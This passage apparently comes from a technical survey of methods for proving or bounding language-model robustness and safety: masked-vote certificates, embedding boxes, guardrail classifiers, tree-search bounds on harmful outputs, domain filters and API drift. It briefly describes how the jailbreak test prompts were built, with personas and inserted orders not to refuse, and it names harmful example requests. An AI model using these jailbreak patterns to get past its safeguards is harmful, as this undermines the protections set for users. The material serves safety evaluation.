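The second step has a more basic problem. The voting argument requires two copies to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. In Wang and colleagues' example, however, the program fills a gap with a substitute for the hidden word. If the filler depends on that word, replacing "good" with "awful" also changes the filler, so it can affect copies in which the word is hidden.

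The clustering causes a similar difficulty, because the limit on how far the vote can shift holds for all copies together, not for a selection that depends on the text. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering increases the certified number if it raises the winning class's share of the votes enough and lowers the other classes' shares, but this does not show that the limit still holds after the selection.

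They also multiply the probability that a changed word is visible by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because not every visible change affects the answer. γ is a worst-case value in the proof, but in the experiments they replace it with the winning class's share of the votes on the unaltered text. Suppose this share is 0.85 in the ten-word example. For two changed words, the strict calculation gives 0.85 − 0.378 = 0.472, which is not a majority. With γ = 0.85, the result rises to 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.378 ≈ 0.529, and the method issues a certificate.

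The replacement is justified only if the vote does not depend on whether the changed words are visible. An attacker would pick words whose visibility does affect the vote. For example, copies of "truly wonderful film" that show "wonderful" are probably classified as positive more often than the rest. The averages are therefore better understood as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

Even a valid certificate could be undesirable for mathematics problems. If it covers every one-word change, it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same when "five" is replaced with "seven", even though the correct answer should usually change.

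Wang and colleagues also attacked the method directly, using the open-weight model Vicuna. TextBugger, a program that introduces misspellings and word substitutions, succeeded on 41.3 per cent of the SST-2 reviews against their method, 44.6 per cent against SelfDenoise and 52.3 per cent against RanMASK. The ranking matches the table, but the improvement is modest.

### Regions around sentences

Another approach keeps exact proofs but applies them to a much smaller network. Casadio and colleagues verify only a small classifier, not the transformer encoder that supplies its sentence vectors. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, which came out of their work, does the same.

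They chose two tasks in which a mistake could have legal or medical consequences. In one, the classifier has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and in the other, it has to recognise medical questions. A system could use such a classifier as a filter and pass these questions to fixed rules instead of a language model.

A cube around a sentence's vector is a simple choice of region to verify, but it may not contain any other sentence. So Casadio and colleagues also produced variants of each sentence, using edits such as typing errors, word changes and automatic paraphrases, then embedded the variants and drew a box around them. They rotated the coordinates to make the boxes fit more tightly.

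They measured the share of regions that a verifier can certify, and generalisability, which is their term for the share of newly edited sentences whose vectors fall inside the regions. In the table, the boxes for robot questions come from word edits and those for medical questions from paraphrases.

| Region | Robot questions: certified | Robot questions: sentences inside | Medical: certified | Medical: sentences inside |
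|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around edited sentences | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The first row comes from ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and the others from Marabou. The smallest cubes are almost all certified, but for medical questions they contain only 10 of 11,209 edited sentences. Anyone choosing cubes by certified share alone would pick these nearly empty ones.

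The boxes and the larger cubes have similar volumes, but more of the boxes can be certified, and the boxes contain at least as many sentences. A region's shape therefore matters as well as its size. For robot questions, the boxes together fill less than 10⁻²² per cent of the space spanned by the training sentences but contain almost half of the edited sentences.

Training on the worst points in the boxes raised the certified share from 11.7 to 45.1 per cent for robot questions and from 61.6 to 82.2 per cent for medical ones. Adding the edited sentences to the training data did not help, and it lowered the medical share to 38.2 per cent.

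In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues combined all the types of edits and counted only the sentences inside certified boxes. For the best classifier, 73.5 per cent of the medical boxes were certified, and these contained 70.6 per cent of the edited sentences. But the edited sentences appear to be the same ones that defined the boxes, since the totals match. If so, the second figure mostly repeats the first and shows little about sentences that users might write.

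Larger encoders gave worse results. When the encoder had 2.7 billion parameters instead of 22 million, the certified share fell from 73.5 to 24.9 per cent for medical questions and from 21.9 to 11.6 per cent for robot questions.

A certified region can also contain sentences that belong to another category, which Casadio and colleagues call an embedding error. This affected at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for robot questions and none of the medical ones. One misplaced sentence was "You a chump", an edited version of "Are you a chump?". Some edits also changed the correct label. Two annotators judged that only 78 and 70 per cent of a sample of rephrased robot questions still belonged to their original category, and they often disagreed about which ones.

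The proof does not extend to the encoder's behavior. To find out whether a new sentence is covered, someone has to embed it and check whether its vector lies in a certified region, and at that point they could just as easily run the classifier. The certificate is therefore useful only for sentences nobody has tried yet, and for these the link between a sentence's meaning and the certified region is supported by samples, not proved.

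### Guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) moved the region even closer to the output. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen text entering or leaving a language model for harmful content. Developers usually assess these classifiers by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful text past them.

Kezins and colleagues trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one and recorded the vector just before the final step. They then drew either one box around all these vectors or several boxes around clusters of them. The final step computes a weighted sum *z* and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The classifier flags a text if the score is above a threshold.

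This step has an exact answer because, as in the earlier example with "good", *z* is lowest at one corner of the box. If *z* is 0.3 there, the lowest score is about 0.57. The box is then safe at the threshold of 0.48 that Kezins and colleagues used for BERT, but not at the 0.80 they used for Llama.

None of the three classifiers passed, whether with one box or several. Running them on the 10,000 texts was enough to establish this, because a box that contains a misclassified text can never be certified, and some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes were misclassified, with scores as low as 0.002 to 0.07. The results do show that a small test can miss such errors, since the Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in its evaluation.

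The boxes also described toxicity poorly for the largest model, Llama. A single box contained only 23 per cent of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back for testing, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28 per cent.

They also tried a probabilistic version, which fits one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the vectors and computes the probability that a vector drawn from those distributions is flagged. This probability was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100 per cent but also caused more false alarms. On the test set, the share of BERT's flagged texts that were toxic fell from 93 to 63 per cent.

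These probabilities are only as accurate as the fitted distributions. GPT-2 has the best result here, although it was the worst of the three at separating toxic from harmless texts in the ordinary test. BERT caught 86 per cent of the toxic test texts, far more than the 55 per cent its fitted distribution predicts. The fit may be poor, or the 100 test texts may differ from the other 10,000.

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate covers only the final classifier, not the transformer that encodes the text. They also cannot turn an unsafe point in a box back into a prompt. Even if a box had passed, a small change to a toxic text could have moved its vector outside the box, where the proof would not have applied.

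### The guarantees compared

The table lists what each method keeps fixed or allows to vary, and the largest model on which researchers tested it.

| Method | Perturbation set | Guarantee | Weights needed? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training by Jia's and Huang's groups | all combinations of listed replacements | deterministic | yes, and special training | about 100,000 parameters |
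| Attention bounds by Liu and colleagues | ball around the vectors of chosen words | deterministic | yes | TinyBERT |
| Gap-filling proofs by Stambler and colleagues | reorderings of a string within a prompt | deterministic | yes | one-layer transformer |
| Voting over masked copies | any replacement of up to a certain number of words | statistical | no | around a billion parameters |
| CluCERT by Wang and colleagues | word changes in a shortened text | statistical, but with an estimated factor | no | GPT-3.5 |
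| Sentence regions by Casadio and colleagues | box or cube around sentence vectors | deterministic | yes, for the small classifier | small classifier on a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder |
| Guardrail regions by Kezins and colleagues | box or fitted distribution around the final vectors of toxic texts | deterministic for boxes (none passed), probabilistic for distributions | yes, for the final step, plus access to the vectors | final step of Llama-3.1-8B |

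## What can be guaranteed about text that a model generates?

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the predicted class stays the same across a perturbation set. Generated text has no such class, and many different outputs can be correct. If someone asks how to list the files in a folder, for example, several commands work, and each can come with a different explanation. A changed output is not necessarily a fault, so proving that the output never changes would be pointless. The voting methods from the previous section also can't be applied directly, because two free-form answers rarely match word for word.

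The output can also change when the prompt doesn't. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

*L*(*y* | *x*) = *L*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *L*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · *L*(*y*_N | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*_N−1)

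The last token marks the end of the response. Since almost any response has some small probability, a guarantee usually has to limit how probable the bad ones are. Someone must first define "bad", typically with a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a response. The probability of an acceptable response is then

*P*(*x*) = the sum of *L*(*y* | *x*) over all responses *y* that the checker accepts

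Researchers make claims of different scope about this probability:

- One prompt: for this particular *x*, *P*(*x*) is at least 0.95.
- A distribution of prompts: for at least 90 per cent of the prompts drawn from a stated source, *P*(*x*) is at least 0.95.
- Every prompt: *P*(*x*) is at least 0.95 whatever *x* is.

Only a claim about every prompt holds against an attacker who is free to choose the prompt.

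### Searching the tree of possible responses

The possible responses to one prompt form a tree whose root is the empty text and whose branches each add a token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores this tree and tracks the total probability of the responses accepted and rejected so far. Suppose the responses that the checker has accepted have a total probability of 0.62, and the rejected ones 0.25. The search has not yet resolved the remaining 0.13. *P* must therefore lie between 0.62, its value if the checker rejected all the remaining text, and 0.75, its value if the checker accepted all of it.

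This interval is guaranteed to be correct, whereas an estimate from random samples can be wrong by chance. Sampling also wastes computation by generating the same likely responses repeatedly. The tree search visits each text once, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Each extension takes one forward pass, a single run of the network that gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

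Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to show all files in a directory. The checker rejects any command that contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the path of the password file.

| Forward pass | Text extended | Its probability | Bounds on *P* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | ls | 0.60 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | ls -la | 0.36 | 0.48 to 1 |
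| 4 | echo | 0.15 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 5 | rm | 0.12 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | echo ~ | 0.10 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | rm -rf | 0.10 | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | rm -rf /home | 0.09 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The bounds change only when the checker evaluates a finished response. After the third pass, for example, it accepts "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18), which add up to the lower bound of 0.48.

The search stops after eight passes because no unresolved piece of text then has a probability above the user's tolerance of 0.08. The tolerance applies to the probability of each piece separately and doesn't limit the width of the interval. Eight pieces remain, each with a probability of at most 0.06, but their probabilities add up to 0.33.

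Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so a search can reach every unfinished text above the tolerance by extending only texts that are also above it. Any method has to extend all of these texts, or some would remain unresolved, and a search that extends the most probable text first extends only these. At each length, fewer than 1/ε texts can have a probability above the tolerance ε, so with a tolerance of 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 passes.

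This order is optimal for reaching the tolerance, but not necessarily for proving a prompt safe. In a test on code generation with the model Qwen3-4B, the standard search proved 54 of 300 prompts safe. A variant that favoured branches where violations seemed likely proved 73 safe, using about 30 per cent more passes.

### What the checker can test

The checker can be any program that always gives the same yes-or-no answer for the same response. If no later text can repair a violation, the search can also reject an unfinished response. In the toy example, this would discard "rm" and "chmod" immediately, save three passes and lower the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

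Some checkers test correctness. In one experiment, models answered 100 mathematics problems with formulas, and a solver checked whether each formula equalled the reference answer for all values of the variables. With at most 100 passes per problem, the average bounds were 0.343 to 0.356 for Qwen3-4B, 0.395 to 0.439 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.404 to 0.426 for Qwen3-30B and 0.435 to 0.454 for Llama 3.3 70B. Wadhwa and colleagues rank the models by their lower bounds. The intervals prove that Llama beat Qwen3-30B on this set, but not that it beat Qwen2.5-14B, because those two intervals overlap slightly.

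The main experiments used checkers for three kinds of harm:

- Privacy: the response contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the company's emails.
- Insecure code: the response matches one of 64 patterns for unsafe C or C++ code.
- Toxicity: a classifier called Detoxify gives the response, or any beginning of it, a score of at least 0.5.

A prompt counted as risky if the upper bound on *P* was below 0.9, and as safe if the lower bound was above 0.9. The rest were undecided. "Safe" is a generous label, since a safe prompt may still lead to a violation almost one time in ten.

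The table shows how the tolerance affected the results for Qwen3-4B, with 300 prompts per task.

| Task | Tolerance | Risky | Safe | Open | Average width of the interval | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.01 | 100 | 24 | 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
| Insecure code | 0.001 | 104 | 53 | 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| Insecure code | 0.0001 | 108 | 93 | 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 48 | 134 | 118 | 0.268 | 82 |
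| Toxicity | 0.001 | 53 | 144 | 103 | 0.224 | 561 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 54 | 151 | 95 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

Even at the lowest tolerance, about a third of the prompts remained undecided. Safe prompts are often harder to decide than risky ones because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a tiny probability, and the search has to find enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 0.9.

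Sampling did much worse than the tree search on such spread-out responses. On toxicity, with Qwen3-30B, the tree search proved 93 prompts risky and 74 safe in about 175,000 passes, while a sampling-based verifier proved 4 risky and 64 safe in about 740,000. On privacy, where a few addresses carry most of the probability, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed about 13 times as many passes.

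### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not cover whether the checker classifies text correctly. The toy checker would accept "find . -delete", which also deletes files. The privacy checker looks for any address on its list, not just that of the person in the question, so it could count an example address copied from the prompt as a leak. For toxicity, the result depends on the classifier's threshold. In an earlier run with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201.

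The certificates also cover only short responses, of up to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, so they don't rule out insecure code later in a longer answer.

Certificates also depend on how the software picks tokens, so a certificate for one setting doesn't apply to another. The main tests used the model's original probabilities, whereas deployed systems often favour likely tokens. With one such setting, the number of open prompts for insecure code fell from 144 to 9, and almost all of them turned out safe. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, no prompts stayed open.

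Even with the same settings, two runs disagreed on three to six of the 300 prompts because the software serving the model computed slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds are certain for the recorded probabilities, but those probabilities may differ slightly when a user sends the same prompt.

### Rare harmful responses

A harmful response may be far too rare for this search to find. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search never prioritises a response with a probability of one in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) looks for such responses directly. Two of its four authors, including Nazeri, work in Oxford's computer science department.

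Their method needs the model's token probabilities and internal vectors, a maximum response length and a checker. It also assumes that harm is permanent, so that once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. The search can then stop at that point and add the probability of the whole branch to a running total:

*p* ≥ the sum of the probabilities of all harmful branches found so far

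where *p* is the probability of a harmful response to the given prompt. The branches don't overlap, so their sum can never exceed *p*.

To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the model's internal vectors for each group and take the difference. The search favours texts whose vectors point in this direction and which are also fairly probable. This is a heuristic, but the lower bound is valid even if the direction is misleading. In that case, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is smaller.

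There is no equally firm upper bound. For that, Nazeri and colleagues draw random responses and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of turning a count into a range with a stated level of confidence. If none of *n* responses is harmful, the upper end at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

The table shows the highest lower bound for each prompt, with the upper bound from sampling at the same settings. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens.

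| Request | Model | Lower bound (proved) | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ingredients of an explosive, supposedly for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.284 |
| ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 |
| software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.31 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.092 |
| how to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.100 |

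Random sampling found nothing harmful in any of these tests, so the lower bound it gave was always zero. If harmful responses to the Wi-Fi prompt were as rare as the proved lower bound, one would have to draw about 23 million responses on average to see one. But the upper bound of 0.092 is two million times the lower bound, and is what sampling would give after only about 38 responses, all harmless. The experiment proves that the model can produce a flagged response, but hardly narrows down how often it does.

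The search is therefore useful for showing that a model isn't perfectly safe and for collecting harmful responses to train against, but it cannot prove a prompt safe, however long it runs. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. With roughly the same budget, the search proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did in all four comparisons, for example 20 against 47 on toxicity with Gemma 3 12B. However, a prompt counted as risky only if violations made up more than a tenth of the probability, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rarer harms.

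They leave the definition of harm to the user, who can supply a word list, a trained classifier or human moderators. For the Wi-Fi prompt, a response counted as harmful if it named any of three programs, including Scapy, a general tool for working with network traffic. One flagged response warned that hacking into someone's Wi-Fi without consent is illegal, then listed Scapy among packages for "network-related tasks", which many people would not call harmful. A word list would also flag a refusal that mentions a listed program to advise against it.

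Another way to study rare harm is to estimate its probability instead of proving a guarantee. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) does this with importance sampling. It samples from unsafe versions of the model, which often produce harmful responses, and weights each response by how much less likely it is under the original model. If a response has a probability of one in a hundred under the unsafe version and one in a million under the original, it counts as a ten-thousandth of a response. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly, but the estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harm that the original can produce.

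### From one prompt to a distribution

A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with an extra comma. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore also draw prompts at random, certify each one, and use the Clopper–Pearson interval to estimate the share of risky prompts in the distribution.

Their distributions consist of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Each combines a request with a persona, such as a "database completion assistant", and a program randomly inserts extra instructions, such as an order not to refuse. The table shows how many of 300 prompts were proved risky, with the 95 per cent interval for the share in the distribution.

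| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45–57%) | 103 (29–40%) | 54 (14–23%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 145 (43–54%) | 117 (33–45%) | 281 (90–96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48–60%) | 120 (34–46%) | 262 (83–91%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 (47–58%) | 97 (27–38%) | 93 (26–37%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 151 (45–56%) | 155 (46–57%) | 279 (90–96%) |

The upper ends of these intervals limit the share of prompts that the method would prove risky, not the share that are actually risky. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the method proved 103 prompts risky and left 143 undecided. The true number of risky prompts in the sample could therefore be anything from 103 to 246, or 34 to 82 per cent.

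*Lumos* (2025) also reports bounds on the probability of a safe answer under random jailbreaks, using 50 jailbreaks for each of ten requests. For Qwen3-4B, the upper bounds were at most 0.21 for three requests. For the other seven, the lower bounds were between 0.54 and 0.79, and the upper bounds were all 1. The method could therefore show that the model handled three requests badly, but not that it handled any of the ten reliably.

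When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning is a second source of randomness. It is usually too long for a tree search, so Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 samples of reasoning for each of ten prompts and certified the answer that followed each sample. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some samples and safe after others. The bounds on the answer are proved for a given piece of reasoning, but how often such reasoning occurs is again estimated statistically.

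In all these cases, the statistics apply only to the distribution that the researchers chose, not to prompts that an attacker picks.

### Bounding the output for every prompt

One way to cover every prompt is to filter the output using a quantity that doesn't depend on the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), most of them at Oxford, use this idea in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* to keep a chatbot on its subject. They adapt a technique that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak developed to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. They cite La Malfa's thesis as an example of earlier work that certified classification rather than generation.

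Their system, VALID, combines a general language model *L* with a much smaller guide model *G*, trained only on text about the permitted subject. *G* never sees the prompt. It assigns a probability *G*(*y*) to the response alone, which should be very low for text on other subjects. For a prompt *x*, VALID works as follows:

1. It draws a response *y* of *N* tokens from *L*.
2. It returns *y* if log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, where *k* is a threshold chosen in advance.
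3. Otherwise it tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then declines to answer.

The bound follows from looking at one response *y* and one try. If *y* fails the test for this prompt, the system never returns it. If *y* passes, the test itself guarantees that *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*), and the system cannot return *y* more often than *L* proposes it. With *T* tries, the probability is at most *T* times as large. Writing *M* for the complete system,

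*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*) for every prompt *x*

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit. The perturbation set is therefore the set of all possible prompts, and the proof requires no analysis of the layers of *L*.

If *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that *G* gives the tokens of the response, the bound equals *T*(2^*k* · *g*)^*N*. The table shows the bound for two invented ten-token responses, with *k* = 3 and a single try.

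| | On the subject | Off the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability under *L* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average token probability under *G* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ratio (must be at most 2³ = 8) | 4 | 40 |
| Result | returned | rejected |
| Bound for any prompt | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 | 0.08¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

To get the off-topic response past the filter, an attacker would need a prompt that lowers the response's average token probability under *L* to 0.08 or less. *L* would then almost never produce the response.

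### Results and the cost of refusing

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, *L* was Llama 3 8B and *G* had 184 million parameters. The off-topic texts were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography.

With *k* set so that the filter wrongly rejected 10 per cent of on-topic texts, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 per cent of off-topic texts in all three domains. In the medical test, the bound for 99 per cent of off-topic responses was at least a million times lower than the probability that *L* assigned them after an ordinary prompt.

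If a deployer wants one limit ε to hold for all off-topic responses in a test set, the response with the weakest bound determines how strict the filter has to be. This is often a short response. In the invented example, the off-topic bound for a two-token response would be 0.0064. For medical questions, a limit of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting about 15 per cent of on-topic responses when the system had only one try. Allowing more tries reduces refusals but raises the bound in proportion to the number of tries.

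To measure how much this reduces usefulness, Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. They counted a question as solved if the model chose the right answer and the filter accepted the reference answer.

| Limit on each off-topic response | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The filter rejected about one in eleven correct answers at the looser limit and more than a third at the stricter one. These scores are only a rough guide to real use, because the test applied the filter to reference answers instead of the model's own text.

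Using *G* alone would make a filter unnecessary, but *G* answers questions much worse than the combined system. There, *G* only has to recognise the subject, which a small model can do.

### Many unlikely responses

The bound applies to each off-topic response separately, but a deployer wants to know the probability of getting any of them. Adding up the bounds would give a valid answer, but there are far too many possible responses to list. If a harmful text has 20 places where either of two words would do, it has about a million versions. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ for each version means their total probability is at most about 0.0001, but with a limit of 10⁻⁵ the bounds add up to about 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

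Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. They suggest a probability limit of about 10⁻⁹. The system handles about 315 million requests a year, so this limit is roughly right for a single off-topic response. But if 1,000 different off-topic responses each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the system would produce about 315 off-topic responses a year.

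The limit ε is also established only for the off-topic texts in the test set. The formula holds for every response, but nobody has proved that *G* assigns a low probability to all the texts a deployer would want to prevent. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that *G* may not distinguish between sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it probably can't stop it from giving wrong medical advice.

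Because the filter ignores the prompt, it can also accept answers to off-topic questions. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax chatbot to a question about tax returns, but the same words could pass the filter as an answer to "How often should I shower?". Emde and colleagues suggest training *L* to repeat the subject in its answers so that *G* could recognise it.

### Proofs about the software around a model

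When a language model can take actions, such as deleting files, it may be easier to check the action than the text. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, treats the model's outputs as proposals. A separate program permits an action only if it can prove that the action meets conditions written in advance, and Lean, a proof checker, verifies the proof. The method requires no guarantee about the model itself.

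Koomullil tries to prove only that an output meets a stated specification, not that it is correct about the world. In a test in an isolated file system, Koomullil's program blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions inserted, compared with 28 per cent for a list of forbidden commands, and blocked no harmless deletions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the specification did not rule them out.

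## What can be established about a model that can only be queried?

Users of a language model as a service can only query it, so they cannot run verifiers that need its weights. In *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa and colleagues describe the resulting problems of accessibility, replicability, reliability and trustworthiness. Companies sold the most powerful models of 2023 this way, which made the most influential models the hardest to analyse.

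Access to a model depends partly on price. Providers typically charge by the token, and some languages need so many more tokens than English that using a model in them can cost up to fifteen times as much. Testing is also expensive. La Malfa and colleagues estimate that running all the experiments in one large benchmarking project would have cost about $18,250 at GPT-3.5 Turbo prices, not counting machines and staff.

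### Models that change under the same name

A company that runs software as a service can replace it at any time, often without users noticing. This lets the company fix faults quickly, but it makes experiments hard to repeat. On 11 May 2023, for example, OpenAI removed an older version of GPT-3.5 from its list of available models. Researchers who had tested that version in April could no longer check their results, and everyone else had to trust their records. Downloadable models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

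Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly an audit can go out of date. In September 2025, four language models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch was the same each time except for the founder's name and university. When Facchini tried to repeat the test a year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service.

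The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name, including the date, but its answers to byte-identical prompts had changed. In 2025, the model offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than those with White American names. A year later, this difference had disappeared. The advantage of founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

Each test consisted of 5,400 queries but used only 36 names, so the queries were not independent. When Facchini accounted for this, no single change was statistically significant, although the nine measured effects taken together had changed (p = 0.005). A further run five weeks after the second test found no detectable change, which suggests that the difference over the year was more than ordinary variation. In 2025, Facchini did not record which model the service reported using.

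A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. The model used step-by-step thinking on 59 per cent of repeated queries in June and on all of them in a later run. One component of its measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the drift.

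### Why the same prompt gives different answers

One way to check whether a model has been replaced is to save its answers to a fixed list of prompts and compare them with later ones. Storing a hash of each answer is enough, since this short code almost certainly changes if any character of the text changes. La Malfa and colleagues point out that this check is not sound. Two different models can give the same answers to the chosen prompts, and an unchanged model can give different answers because its output is partly random.

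Some of this randomness is deliberate. If a token *i* has the score *z_i*, the model picks it with a probability proportional to

e^(*z_i*/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that many services let users choose. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the first with a probability of 0.73, and at 0.2 with a probability of 0.993. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so one would expect the same answer every time.

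In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

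The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it groups its additions, so the answer to one user's prompt can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

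Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for any number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26 with this change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced only one.

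The slowdown from determinism has shrunk since then. *LLM-42* (2026), from January, found that a single request for a deterministic answer could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggested this as a reason few services offered the option. By November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, had reduced the extra time per token to between 4 and 17 per cent. They also found that changing only the load on the server changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

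La Malfa and colleagues asked companies to offer a fully deterministic mode for scientific use, and speed is no longer a strong argument against it. They also note the commercial objection that competitors might find a deterministic model easier to imitate, though researchers disagree about how good such imitations are. A deterministic mode would make the hash check more useful, since a changed answer would prove that something in the system had changed. But unchanged answers would not show whether answers to other prompts had also stayed the same.

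*Language-Models-as-a-Service* recommends that researchers control the settings they can and allow for the remaining variation. A later evaluation paper that La Malfa also co-wrote, *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024), follows this advice. It uses temperature zero by default while acknowledging that this does not guarantee identical answers. It also warns that the tested models could change at any time, which it describes as a problem outsiders cannot solve.

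### Testing for a changed or substituted model

Outsiders can at least detect many changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this several times on two dates and then apply a statistical test:

1. They average the values for each token on each date.
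2. They compute the average absolute difference between the two dates.
3. They repeatedly shuffle all the samples into two random groups and compute the same difference for these.

If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed. In tests on open-weight models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Checking a model every hour at GPT-4.1 prices costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares longer texts. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) and found 37 suspected changes.

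Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore uses only the returned text. Its method searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place, because even a slight change in the model then affects how often each appears. The method worked on endpoints from 34 providers.

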